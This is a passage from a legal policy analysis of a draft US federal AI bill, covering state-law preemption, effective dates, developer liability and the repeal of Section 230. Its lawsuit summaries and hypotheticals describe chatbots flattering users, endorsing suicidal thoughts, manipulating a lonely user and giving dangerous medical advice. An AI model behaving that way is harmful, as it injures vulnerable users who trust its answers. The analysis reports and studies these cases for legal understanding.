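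| XII | Digital replicas | NO FAKES Act | Preempts some state claims, with three exceptions (Sec. 1202(g)) |
| XIII | Subpoenas for training records | TRAIN Act | No clause |
| XIV | Marking where content comes from | COPIED Act | No preemption; states may keep enforcing their own laws (Sec. 1406) |
| XV | Copyright and AI training | No named bill | No clause; copyright is already federal law |
| XVI | Federal purchases of "unbiased" AI | Trump's executive order on "woke AI" | No clause; binds federal agencies only |
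| XVII | Preemption, severability, effective date | No named bill | Preempts no "generally applicable law" (Sec. 1701) |

Some parts of the draft are inconsistent with each other. Section 422 provides that the children's safety rules leave the meaning of Section 230 unchanged, although Title III repeals Section 230. Title I lets a state attorney general sue when a "covered platform" breaks its rules, but the title regulates chatbot developers and never defines a covered platform, so a developer could argue that the states have no power to sue it. A committee could easily fix these errors, but they matter here because judges usually assume that the parts of a statute are consistent, and several disputes about the preemption clauses depend on that assumption.

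### What changed since December

The most important change for the states is that the March draft omits the clause in Section 4 of the December outline that would have stopped them from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 therefore no longer faces an express override. Blackburn also dropped the federal safety rules that came with that clause and the yearly progress reports that companies pursuing artificial general intelligence would have sent to a federal safety institute. The main requirement left for the most powerful models is the evaluation program in Title VI.

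The second big change is to Section 230. In the December outline, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office proposed a "Bad Samaritan" exception, which would have removed the legal shield from platforms that purposely solicit or facilitate criminal content. The March draft repeals the whole section. Repeal would expand the reach of state law, because the shield also blocks most state-law claims. Someone defamed by a stranger on a forum can sue the stranger but usually not the forum. After the repeal, state courts could apply their ordinary defamation and negligence rules to the forum too. The repeal, in Title III, would give states a power they have not had since 1996, and that power is probably greater than any the preemption clauses would take away.

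Six other parts of the outline have no counterpart in the draft:

- the right to sue companies that train AI on personal data or copyrighted works without consent;
- group licensing of copyrighted works;
- priority for American buyers of advanced chips;
- the special rules for the largest platforms;
- a plan to use federal land and cleaned-up toxic waste sites for data centers, housing or power;
- the housing fund.

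Title XV would give copyright owners a replacement for the lost right to sue by stopping developers from defending unauthorized training as fair use. The draft offers no such replacement to people whose browsing history or location data companies use for training.

Some provisions survive in a narrower form. The duty of care now covers developers of chatbots rather than of all AI, although Senator Marsha Blackburn's office still referred to "AI developers" in its summary of the draft, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The bias audits now look only for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation, while the December outline also covered characteristics such as race and sex. This change removes the outline's clash with Trump's executive order and leaves Colorado's rules on automated decisions about jobs and housing with even less of a federal counterpart that might replace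 or contradict them.

### The clauses on state law

#### Liability

Under Section 734, the liability title (Title VII) "supersedes State law only where State law conflicts" with it. Strict state laws will seldom conflict with a federal right to sue, because a developer can comply with both. A lenient law might, for example if it gave full immunity to any developer whose system had passed a state safety audit. Under Title VII, a court may consider compliance with safety rules, but compliance does not defeat a claim. An injured user could therefore still bring the federal claim, even if the immunity law barred claims under state law.

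Section 721 supports this reading. It bars contract terms that unreasonably limit liability under the title "or applicable State law", which makes sense only if state claims continue.

To win a defective-design claim under Title VII, the injured person normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. If a state did not require that proof, a developer could make a more ambitious argument: that the state law obstructs the federal purpose by upsetting a balance Congress struck. This argument would be hard to win because Title VII does not make the federal claim exclusive, but Section 734 does not rule it out because it leaves "conflicts" undefined.

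#### Children's safety and chatbots

Section 441 preempts a state law only to the extent that the law conflicts with the title on children's safety. It also allows states to enact laws that give minors "greater protection". The law firm Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* concluded that state child-safety laws would fall only where they directly conflicted with the federal standards. The federal rules would thus be a minimum in most cases.

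The two sentences can still conflict. Title IV requires platforms to let parents view the privacy settings of users under 17. If a state prohibited this for 16-year-olds to protect them from abusive parents, no platform could obey both laws. The first sentence would preempt the state law, but the state could defend it under the second as providing greater protection. Section 441 does not specify which sentence prevails.

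Two smaller provisions also affect what states can do. Section 422 preserves state laws on student privacy. Under Section 419, state attorneys general may enforce the title's specific safeguards but not its general duty of care, and they may not base a state-law case on a breach of that duty. Without this limit, a state could enforce the federal duty through its own law, since some consumer-protection statutes, including California's, treat a breach of another law as a violation in itself. A state that wanted to enforce a duty of care against platforms would have to write its own, as Section 441 allows.

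Section 505(e), in the chatbot title, prevents the title from affecting any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users. It does not extend that protection to weaker state laws, but it does not preempt them either, and nothing else in the title expressly does.

#### Digital replicas

Only Section 1202(g) preempts state law without requiring a conflict. It would displace state claims that protect a person's voice and likeness against a digital replica "in an expressive work". The draft does not define that term. It presumably covers songs and films but not a cloned voice in a fraudulent phone call, which states could go on regulating. Three exceptions then remove most of what the clause covers:

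- claims about digital replicas under state statutes or common law that existed the day before enactment;
- claims under state statutes specifically about sexually explicit or election-related replicas;
- claims against distributors of tools that can produce replicas, again if the state law existed the day before enactment.

The March clause on digital replicas would therefore override mostly future state laws. Existing claims would continue, but states could not add new ones outside the exceptions. This is narrower than Blackburn's December proposal to "largely preempt" state replica laws. States would have a reason to act early, because a bill usually takes months to pass Congress and any replica law they enacted before the president signed the federal one would not be preempted.

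#### Titles without a preemption clause

Several titles that impose duties on companies do not mention preemption, including those on chatbot developers' duty of care, the evaluation of advanced systems and bias audits. A court could still find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one under these titles, but a company would have to prove the conflict without a preemption clause to cite.

State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules by suing under Titles IV, V, VII and XIV, and under Title I if courts overlook its drafting error about covered platforms. Under Titles I, IV and XIV, a state could not start such a case while the Federal Trade Commission was suing the same defendant for the same violation.

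### What Section 1701 would preserve

Section 1701 provides that, "notwithstanding any other provision of this Act", nothing in the act preempts "any generally applicable law", such as common law or "a scheme of sectoral governance". In the December outline, the words "that may address artificial intelligence" came directly after these two examples. In March, Blackburn inserted "including a law, regulation, or other provision having the force or effect of law" before those words. The dispute over Section 1701 is mainly about what that insertion does.

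On the narrow reading, a generally applicable law is one that does not single out AI, and the new phrase only confirms that such a law keeps its protection when someone applies it to AI. For example, a state ban on deceptive advertising "may address" AI when a company lies about what its chatbot can do. The summary by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office fits this reading because it describes the clause as protecting "any generally applicable law that may address artificial intelligence", so the words about AI describe a law that is already general.

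The law firm Fox Rothschild read the clause more broadly. It wrote in its summary that the bill would not preempt "laws addressing artificial intelligence", which suggests that a statute written only for AI would also survive. The text gives this reading some support. Section 1701 treats "sectoral governance" as an example of generally applicable law, even though rules for a single industry, such as insurance, are not general in the ordinary sense. Blackburn also presumably added the phrase about laws and regulations for a reason, and it changes little on the narrow reading.

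The narrow reading is still the stronger one. If every AI statute counted as generally applicable, the words "generally applicable" would be redundant, and Blackburn could have written that the act preempts no state law. The conflict clauses in Sections 441 and 734 would also displace little state law. The broad reading could even protect state laws that undercut the act's liability title. A state statute giving AI developers immunity addresses AI, so a developer could argue that Section 1701 preserved its immunity against that title.

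In *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), Barnes & Thornburg called the preemption framework "largely permissive of state regulation" and warned clients not to assume that they could retire their programs for complying with state AI laws. The firm thought the savings clause might preserve many state laws on bias audits, transparency and algorithmic accountability. That reasoning is doubtful for laws that apply only to automated systems, because the clause would cover them only if read broadly. But the advice still holds, because the draft would not displace most such laws even without the savings clause.

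Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) lists "preempting state law" among the bill's broad implications, but describes the bill's preemption as more limited than what the White House wanted. The firm advises companies to assume that state AI laws remain enforceable unless federal law or a court expressly preempts them. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) says the draft suggests Congress might not rely on "a single blunt preemption clause". The firm expects immediate questions about which state AI statutes would survive.

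Blackburn's own account does not answer those questions. In a statement quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird, she presented the draft as a response to Trump's call to "solve the patchwork of state laws that has hindered AI innovation". Her office's summary covers Section 1701 in one line and names no state law that the act would end.

#### Does Section 1701 cancel the digital replica clause?

Section 1701 should prevail over Section 1202(g) wherever it applies, even though courts usually favor the more specific provision, which here is Section 1202(g). Section 1701 applies "notwithstanding any other provision," wording that courts normally read as giving a provision priority, and Blackburn did not exempt the digital replica title from it.

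How much effect Section 1202(g) would have depends on how Section 1701 is read. On the narrow reading, Section 1701 would preserve future state laws that protect a person's voice against all imitation, whether by software or a human impressionist, but states still could not pass most new laws that target only digital replicas. The broad reading would allow those laws too, which would leave Section 1202(g) with no effect and make its three detailed exceptions pointless. That is another reason to doubt the broad reading, though a weaker one than usual, because Section 1202(g) is part of the NO FAKES Act, which was presumably not written with Section 1701 in mind.

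### How five kinds of state law would fare

As in December, the savings clause matters to a state law only if another provision would displace that law, so the two readings usually lead to the same result. The table applies both readings to four statutes, an ordinary lawsuit, and one case where the results differ.

| State law | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act, or its 2026 replacement | Stands | Stands | No federal rule displaces it |
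| California's SB 53 | Stands | Stands | The December clause against it is gone |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Stands | Stands | Exceptions for existing law in Sec. 1202(g) |
| A stricter state chatbot law | Stands | Stands | Sec. 505(e) |
| An ordinary negligence suit | Stands | Stands | Sec. 1701 names common law |
| A new state law against AI voice clones in songs, passed after enactment | Falls | Stands | Sec. 1202(g) against Sec. 1701 |

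#### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's original act and its 2026 replacement both apply specifically to automated decisions, so on the narrow reading neither is generally applicable and Section 1701 would not protect them. But they would not need that protection, because a company could comply with both federal and Colorado law. It could have a federal auditor check its hiring software for political bias and also carry out the impact assessments required by Colorado's original act or send the notices required by the replacement.

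Title XVI of the draft addresses Trump's concern about truthful answers, but its rule applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It would not conflict with Colorado's rules for a private employer.

#### California's SB 53

Title VI uses the same computing threshold as SB 53, so developers would often be subject to both laws. They would give the Department of Energy their code and training data on request, and would publish their safety frameworks under SB 53. The two laws could conflict if the department classified test results that California required a company to publish. SB 53 reduces that risk by letting developers redact documents to comply with federal law.

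California could probably also adopt the emergency shutdown power that the December outline would very likely have blocked. Title VI requires a developer to take part in the federal program before releasing an advanced system, but taking part does not give the developer a right to keep the system on the market. A state shutdown order would therefore not contradict any federal permission. A developer might argue that Congress meant to leave such decisions to federal officials, but Title VI contains no such wording.

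#### The ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act is already in force, so the exceptions for existing law would preserve its claims over cloned voices and against distributors of cloning software. Title XII would add a federal claim against some of the same distributors. That claim, which the December outline did not mention, covers tools that are primarily designed to copy a specifically identified person, have little other commercial use, or are sold for that purpose.

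A state that had not passed such a law would be in a weaker position. If it copied the ELVIS Act a year after the federal bill became law, it could argue that a ban on imitating voices with any technology was generally applicable. If it banned only AI-generated voices, that argument would fail on the narrow reading, and the ban could not apply to songs or films unless the exception for sexual or election-related replicas covered it.

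#### A stricter chatbot law

Under Title V, chatbots must disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. A state law requiring the disclosure every 15 minutes would be more protective, and a company that followed it would also satisfy the federal rule.

Laws that protect users in different ways are harder to compare. Title V makes companies verify the age of every user. If a state banned all such checks to protect privacy, it could call its law more protective of users, while the US attorney general could call it less protective of minors. The draft gives no method for weighing these protections against each other, and does not settle whether a court should compare whole laws or individual provisions. If Section 505(e) did not preserve the ban, federal law would override it on the narrow reading because no company could obey both rules. On the broad reading, Section 1701 might preserve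 it, leaving companies subject to two valid but conflicting laws.

#### An ordinary negligence suit

Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice and she sues the developer for negligence under state law. Section 1701 lists common law as its first example, so her suit could go ahead on either reading. She could also bring a federal claim under Title VII.

Courts sometimes find state claims preempted despite an explicit savings clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car was defective because it had no airbag. The statute preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted her claim because the government had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. Section 1701 is more explicit than the clause in that case, which did not mention preemption. The draft also gives chatbot developers no comparable choice.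 The FTC's safeguards under Title I would be minimums, and a court could still find that a careful developer should have done more.

### When the rules would take effect

Under Section 1703, the act takes effect 180 days after enactment unless it provides otherwise. The main exceptions are in the titles on platforms and content.

| Time after enactment | What begins |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Subpoenas for training records (Title XIII) |
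| 180 days | Everything without a date of its own, including the chatbot rules and the liability title |
| 1 year | Platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on personal data (Title IV) |
| 18 months | Children's safety duties for platforms (Title IV) |
| 2 years | Repeal of Section 230 (Title III); AI and editing tools must let users mark the origin of content (Title XIV) |

The Department of Energy would have to set up its evaluation program within 90 days of enactment, but Title VI has no effective date of its own and by default would take effect only after 180 days. A court would probably treat the 90-day deadline as an implied exception to that default. On the default effective date, chatbot companies would have to freeze every existing account until its user had proved their age.

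Title XII, on digital replicas, is the least clear. Liability covers only conduct after enactment, and the cutoff for preserving existing state laws is the day before enactment. But the title sets no start date for its preemption clause, so the default of 180 days after enactment presumably applies. A state that passed a digital replica law during those six months could enforce it until the federal clause took effect and overrode most of it.

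## Developers' liability for harm and the repeal of Section 230

Three titles of Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would change who pays when an AI system or a website causes harm. Title I would put a duty of care on chatbot developers, Title VII would let people injured by any AI system sue in federal court, and Title III would repeal Section 230. Injured people already sue AI companies under state law, so what these titles would add depends on how those cases are going.

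### What injured people can already do

The most important ruling so far came in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway found that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that the First Amendment barred the suit (Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). She also treated Character.AI's model as a product rather than a service (Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*), which allowed Garcia to claim strict liability. Under that rule, the maker of a defective product pays for injuries even if it was careful. The companies later settled her case and similar ones in Colorado, New York and Texas (Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*),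 so no jury decided them.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faces many more suits. In February 2026, a California court consolidated twelve of them (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. In another case, *Raine*, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026)). California courts accept that argument in some product cases without proof that a safer design existed.

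Other suits allege harm from medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

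States have also sued OpenAI, without needing a new federal statute. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas sued under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

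It is much less clear that the plaintiffs will win. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026). Judges have mostly decided whether cases may continue. In April, for instance, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg while a state court considered whether ChatGPT had contributed to his killing of his mother (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

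### Title I: a duty of care for chatbot developers

Title I would require every chatbot developer to take reasonable care in designing, developing and operating its chatbot to prevent and mitigate harm to users. The duty applies where a reasonable person would agree that the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and that the chatbot's design, development and operation contributed to it.

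Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to agree with its users because people enjoy that, and the chatbot then praises an anorexic user's plan to stop eating. The training contributed to the harm, which was foreseeable because some users of any popular chatbot will have eating disorders. The developer would have breached its duty if it had not taken reasonable precautions, such as testing how the chatbot responds to such users.

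The duty covers only harm to users, so Soelberg's mother would have had no protection under Title I if she never used the chatbot herself. The duty also covers only general-purpose chatbots, because the draft's definition excludes programs that give limited replies on a narrow subject, such as an airline's booking assistant.

Title I does not define "harm" or "developer". The FTC would have to write rules setting minimum safeguards but would have no deadline. Because the duty would take effect 180 days after enactment, developers might have to comply before they knew what the FTC considered reasonable.

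The FTC would treat a breach as a violation of one of its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. The penalty for knowingly violating such a rule is currently more than $50,000 per violation. State attorneys general could seek court orders and compensation for their residents. The FTC could join a state's case and move it to federal court.

A drafting error in Title I could limit these state lawsuits. The title refers to "covered platforms," but the draft defines that term only for the children's safety rules in Title IV, where it means social networks and similar forums, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors are likely to use. If a court applied that definition to Title I, a state might be able to sue a social network over its chatbot but not a company that offers only a chatbot.

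Users could not sue under Title I at all. They would have to use Title VII or state law.

### Title VII: a federal right to sue

Title VII reproduces most of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. Durbin had previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified about chatbots that had harmed their children. Blackburn's version differs in three main ways:

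- It covers fewer systems. The original bill defined AI broadly enough to include almost any software that helps people make decisions, perhaps even a tax spreadsheet. Title VII uses the narrower definition in a 2020 federal law.
- It does not expressly reach back in time. The original would have applied to any suit filed after enactment, even over an earlier injury, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* thought might be unfair to defendants. Courts normally presume that new liability covers only later conduct, so the families now suing OpenAI probably could not use Title VII.
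- It omits a clause that expressly let states adopt stronger protections, and keeps only the rule that conflicting state laws give way.

#### Four ways to win

Section 711 gives an injured person four ways to hold a developer liable. Each requires proof that the developer's failure, or the defect, more likely than not caused the harm.

| Claim | What the injured person must show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
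| Negligent design | The developer did not take reasonable care over the design | Normally requires proof of a reasonable alternative design |
| Failure to warn | The developer did not take reasonable care over instructions or warnings | The developer must have known of the risk or had reason to foresee it; it need not warn of obvious risks |
| Broken promise | The system did not match a specific statement the developer made about it | The developer must have made such a statement |
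| Strict liability | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed | No liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification |

To prove negligent design, the injured person must identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced or avoided the risk, and show that leaving it out made the system unsafe. A terrible answer from a chatbot is not enough by itself, but a competitor's chatbot that handles the same question safely would be good evidence. The injured person does not need this proof if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the draft does not define. A chatbot built to encourage self-harm would presumably qualify.

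The requirement to offer an alternative design may be easy to avoid, because the draft ties it to the negligence claim and not to strict liability. An injured person could call the same flaw a "defective condition" and claim strict liability without offering an alternative design. A developer would respond that the requirement covers "any liability action" over a design that makes a product "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase that otherwise appears only in the strict liability provision. But the injured person has the better argument, because the draft expressly refers to the negligence provision. Title VII would then be more generous to injured people than the law of states such as Texas, which generally requires proof of a safer alternative in any defective-design case.

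Developers could not escape liability by arguing that nobody programmed the harmful behavior. Title VII defines "design" to include unexpected behaviors, the choice of training data, and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose). In a negligent-design case, a court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects. This would help plaintiffs when even the developer cannot explain why its model gave a particular answer.

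#### Why following the rules is not a full defense

In negligent-design and failure-to-warn cases, a system that violates a safety statute or regulation automatically counts as defective for the risk the rule addresses. If the system complies, the court may consider that but can still find a defect.

The two are treated differently because safety rules are usually minimums and go out of date. A model might satisfy a rule written in 2027 and still have a flaw that its developer discovered in 2028. If compliance were a complete defense, the developer would have less reason to fix the flaw. The disadvantage is that a company could follow every federal rule and still not know whether it would be liable.

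If a court treated the FTC's minimum safeguards under Title I as safety regulations, an injured user could prove a defect under Title VII by showing that the developer had violated them.

#### Harm, lawsuits and contracts

Title VII defines harm more broadly than ordinary product liability law, which mainly covers physical injury and property damage. It adds financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and a "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". This last phrase might cover a chatbot that manipulates a lonely user into cutting off his family, even if he is not physically hurt or distressed.

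Claims over damaged reputations would raise a constitutional problem. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court found that OpenAI's warnings meant no reasonable person would take the output as fact, and that its work to reduce errors showed it was not negligent. Under Title VII the same plaintiff could claim strict liability, which applies regardless of such efforts. But the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment generally requires some fault in defamation cases, at least on matters of public concern, so courts would probably reject the strict liability claim.

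Injured individuals, their legal representatives, classes of individuals, and the US and state attorneys general could sue in federal court. They could seek compensation and attorney fees, and the US attorney general could also seek civil penalties, though the draft sets no amount for these. The headings of Sections 711 and 712 refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the list of who may sue does not include businesses.

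The deadline to sue is four years after the injured person discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This period does not run for minors, or for people whose mental illness or intellectual disability prevents them from making decisions about their legal rights. Someone whose chatbot had reinforced a psychotic delusion might therefore have more than four years to sue.

Section 721 would make certain contract terms unenforceable, in terms of service and in developers' contracts with companies that use their systems. A developer could not make users waive their rights, unreasonably limit its own liability, or rule out "any forum or procedure". That wording seems to cover terms that force users into arbitration or ban class actions. But the section does not mention arbitration, and the Supreme Court usually enforces arbitration agreements unless Congress clearly overrides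 them.

Foreign developers would have to appoint a US resident to receive legal papers before offering an AI system in the country. If a developer did not, the attorney general could ask a court to block the system. Appointing a US resident would make it easier to sue a foreign developer, but it would not guarantee that a company with no American assets paid a judgment.

### An invented case

A deployer under Title VII is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others. Deployers are not normally liable just for using or owning a system. A deployer is liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system or deliberately misuses it, and so causes harm. A deployer may also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach.

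Suppose an AI company, Alder, trains a general-purpose model that tells users to ask a doctor about prescription drugs. Birch, a health start-up, licenses the model, fine-tunes it on patients' conversations and launches a medical chatbot. The fine-tuning makes the model less cautious. Dana asks the chatbot whether she can stop taking her blood thinner before dental surgery. It tells her to stop for three weeks, and she does and has a stroke.

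Suppose Alder's license prohibited medical use. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated, and that changes the system's purpose, function or design. Birch's fine-tuning seems to meet both conditions, although Birch might argue that Alder should have expected some customers to ignore the license. If the court rejected that argument, Birch would be liable as a developer.

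Dana would need her chat records and medical evidence that stopping the drug caused the stroke. To prove negligent design, she could use Alder's original model as the reasonable alternative, because it would have sent her to a doctor. For strict liability, she would have to show that Birch's chatbot was unreasonably dangerous when Birch released it, and Birch's careful testing would be no defense. If Birch had seen similar errors in testing, small print telling users to consult a doctor might not be an adequate warning. If Birch had advertised that pharmacists checked every answer, and they did not, Dana could also sue over the broken promise.

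Alder would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by Birch's changes. It could still owe part of the damages if it knew that light fine-tuning removed its model's safeguards but did not warn Birch. The draft is unclear about how the companies would divide the damages. It makes each company "jointly and severally liable", which normally means that Dana could collect the whole amount from either, but it limits this liability to "the portion of harm" that company caused.

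The result is less certain if Alder's license allowed medical fine-tuning. Birch would then have made no substantial modification, and the court would have to dismiss it from the case if Alder was a party and could pay. But Alder's model was safe when Alder distributed it, so Dana might lose against Alder too. Her best argument would be that Birch is also a developer, because a developer is anyone who "designs" an AI system, and design includes fine-tuning. A court would probably agree, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the flaw. But then almost any company that fine-tunes a model would be a developer, and the test for substantial modification would matter much less.

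The table shows how insolvency would change the outcome, assuming Dana proves her case and the court treats Birch as the developer of its fine-tuned chatbot.

| Source of the flaw | If the responsible company can pay | If it is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's original model, which Birch used as Alder intended | Alder pays, and the court dismisses Birch | Birch may have to pay everything Alder would have owed |
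| Birch's fine-tuning | Birch pays; Alder owes only for its own fault, if any | Alder still owes only for its own fault, but a clinic that offered the chatbot to patients might have to pay in Birch's place |

If Birch paid for Alder's mistake, it could demand the money back from Alder but would be unlikely to recover much from an insolvent company. This problem is realistic because Character.AI has a Chapter 11 bankruptcy case, according to Moen. The rule protects people like Dana, but it would also give hospitals and banks a reason to buy AI only from suppliers rich enough to pay large judgments.

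### Title III: the repeal of Section 230

Section 230 protects online services in two main ways. They cannot be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and they are not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. Title III would repeal both protections two years after enactment without replacing them.

The title comes from the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced with Durbin on 17 December 2025. Blackburn was one of its ten sponsors, five from each party. Two days later she published her outline, which contained a much narrower "Bad Samaritan" exception.

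#### What the shield still blocks

Courts have already let many suits against social media companies proceed by distinguishing what users post from how a platform works. In a tentative ruling in February 2026, a California judge held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from the state's claim that its algorithms keep young people scrolling (Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026)). By November more than 9,000 cases against social media companies were pending, according to International Business Times' *Social Media Companies Continue To Settle Lawsuits For Millions* (2026).

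In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, call this a "huge deal" because the law's main benefit was ending baseless cases as early as possible. A platform may now have to go through an expensive trial before it can ask an appeals court to apply Section 230.

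Repeal would therefore matter most for claims about the content of users' posts, such as defamation. Before Section 230 became law in 1996, courts treated services differently depending on whether they moderated posts. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe, which did not review posts, to a bookstore, which is liable only if it knows or should know what it is selling. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, which removed offensive posts, as a publisher responsible for everything on its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 partly to reverse the Prodigy ruling.

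Courts might return to those rules after repeal. A platform could then protect itself by deleting any post that drew a complaint or by not moderating at all. Experts cited by The Washington Times (2026) warn of both outcomes. The law firm Manatt expects that platforms may also rely less on ranking posts by how much attention they attract (*Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, 2026).

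#### Does it cover AI output?

Section 230 probably does not cover most of what a chatbot writes, but the question is unsettled. The law protects a company only for information that someone else provided, and not if the company helped create that information, even in part. Chatbots compose new sentences, so their developers seem to be at least partly responsible for the content.

AI companies could argue that a chatbot only "remixes" other people's writing from its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The article cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also rearrange familiar words and are still liable for defamation. The companies' argument is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word.

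The Garcia ruling did not settle whether Section 230 applies to AI. Best Law Firms reported that the judge rejected a Section 230 defense, but according to Bloomberg Government's more detailed account, she did not address it. A Munich court has held that Google's AI search summaries are Google's own content and not just a list of results (Moody, Masnick and colleagues, in *liability*). Section 230 does not apply in Germany, but an American judge could use similar reasoning.

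Repeal would therefore change less for AI companies than for platforms, because AI companies would lose a defense that is already weak, except where their systems repeat other people's material. They could still try that defense in the period of about 18 months between Title VII taking effect and the repeal.

### The arguments over liability

#### Incentives and compensation

Durbin argued that the AI LEAD Act would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A developer usually knows more about its model's weaknesses than a regulator does, and having to pay for injuries gives it a reason to look for those weaknesses before release. Critics can reply, citing the current suits against OpenAI, that state law already provides this incentive. But courts have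 not settled whether chatbots are products, and terms of service can keep users out of court. Title VII would settle whether chatbots are products and limit such terms.

Parents can sue for compensation when a defective toy car injures their child, and Hawley asked why AI should be different. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, gives two reasons. First, many factors contribute to a suicide, so it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused one. Second, if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, it would probably defeat most of these lawsuits.

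Some plaintiffs may lose because causation is difficult to prove, but that difficulty does not justify barring everyone from suing. Title VII would still require plaintiffs to prove causation. OpenAI is already making a related argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it maintains that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

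The First Amendment objection is more serious, because Congress cannot override the Constitution with a statute. Judge Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. Claims about a product's features, such as missing parental controls, are more likely to survive this objection than claims about its words. Dana's claim would be more vulnerable because the chatbot's advice itself injured her.

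#### Over-deterrence

Liability can also make companies too cautious. If Birch pays for every harmful answer but earns little from each helpful one, it may stop answering questions about medication. Patients who cannot easily reach a doctor would lose useful advice.

Supporters can reply that negligence law requires only reasonable care, and OpenAI's success in Georgia suggests that courts give developers credit for trying to prevent errors. This is a good answer for the negligence claims in Title VII, but it does not work for strict liability, under which a developer can be liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

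#### Small and open-source developers

Title VII has no exemption for small companies or for people who give their models away. A student who posts a model online for free would count as a developer. Open-source licenses normally disclaim all liability, but Section 721 might make those disclaimers unenforceable.

Few people would sue a student with no money, and the student would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. But the cost of defending even one suit could discourage volunteers. Ordinary strict liability generally applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products. Adding that limit to Title VII would answer most of this objection without protecting companies such as OpenAI.

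#### Lawful speech

Critics of the repeal fear that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid being sued. Suppose a restaurant threatens to sue a local forum over a negative but truthful review. The First Amendment would still protect the review after repeal, so the forum would probably win in court. But it might have to spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer, which it could avoid by deleting the review.

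Graham answers that Section 230 protects social media companies from "being sued by the people whose lives they destroy" (Office of Senator Lindsey Graham, *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online*, 2025). This is a reason to let people sue the largest platforms over serious harm, but it does not explain why the local forum should lose its protection too. Blackburn's December exception would have fit Graham's complaint better where a platform purposely helped criminals, and it would have left the forum protected.

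## Rules to protect children on platforms and chatbots

Two titles of Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft are about children. Title IV, the Kids Online Safety Act, would regulate social networks, games and similar services without making them check anyone's age. Title V, the GUARD Act, would make chatbot companies check every user's age and block anyone under 18 from using "AI companions".

### Title IV: the Kids Online Safety Act

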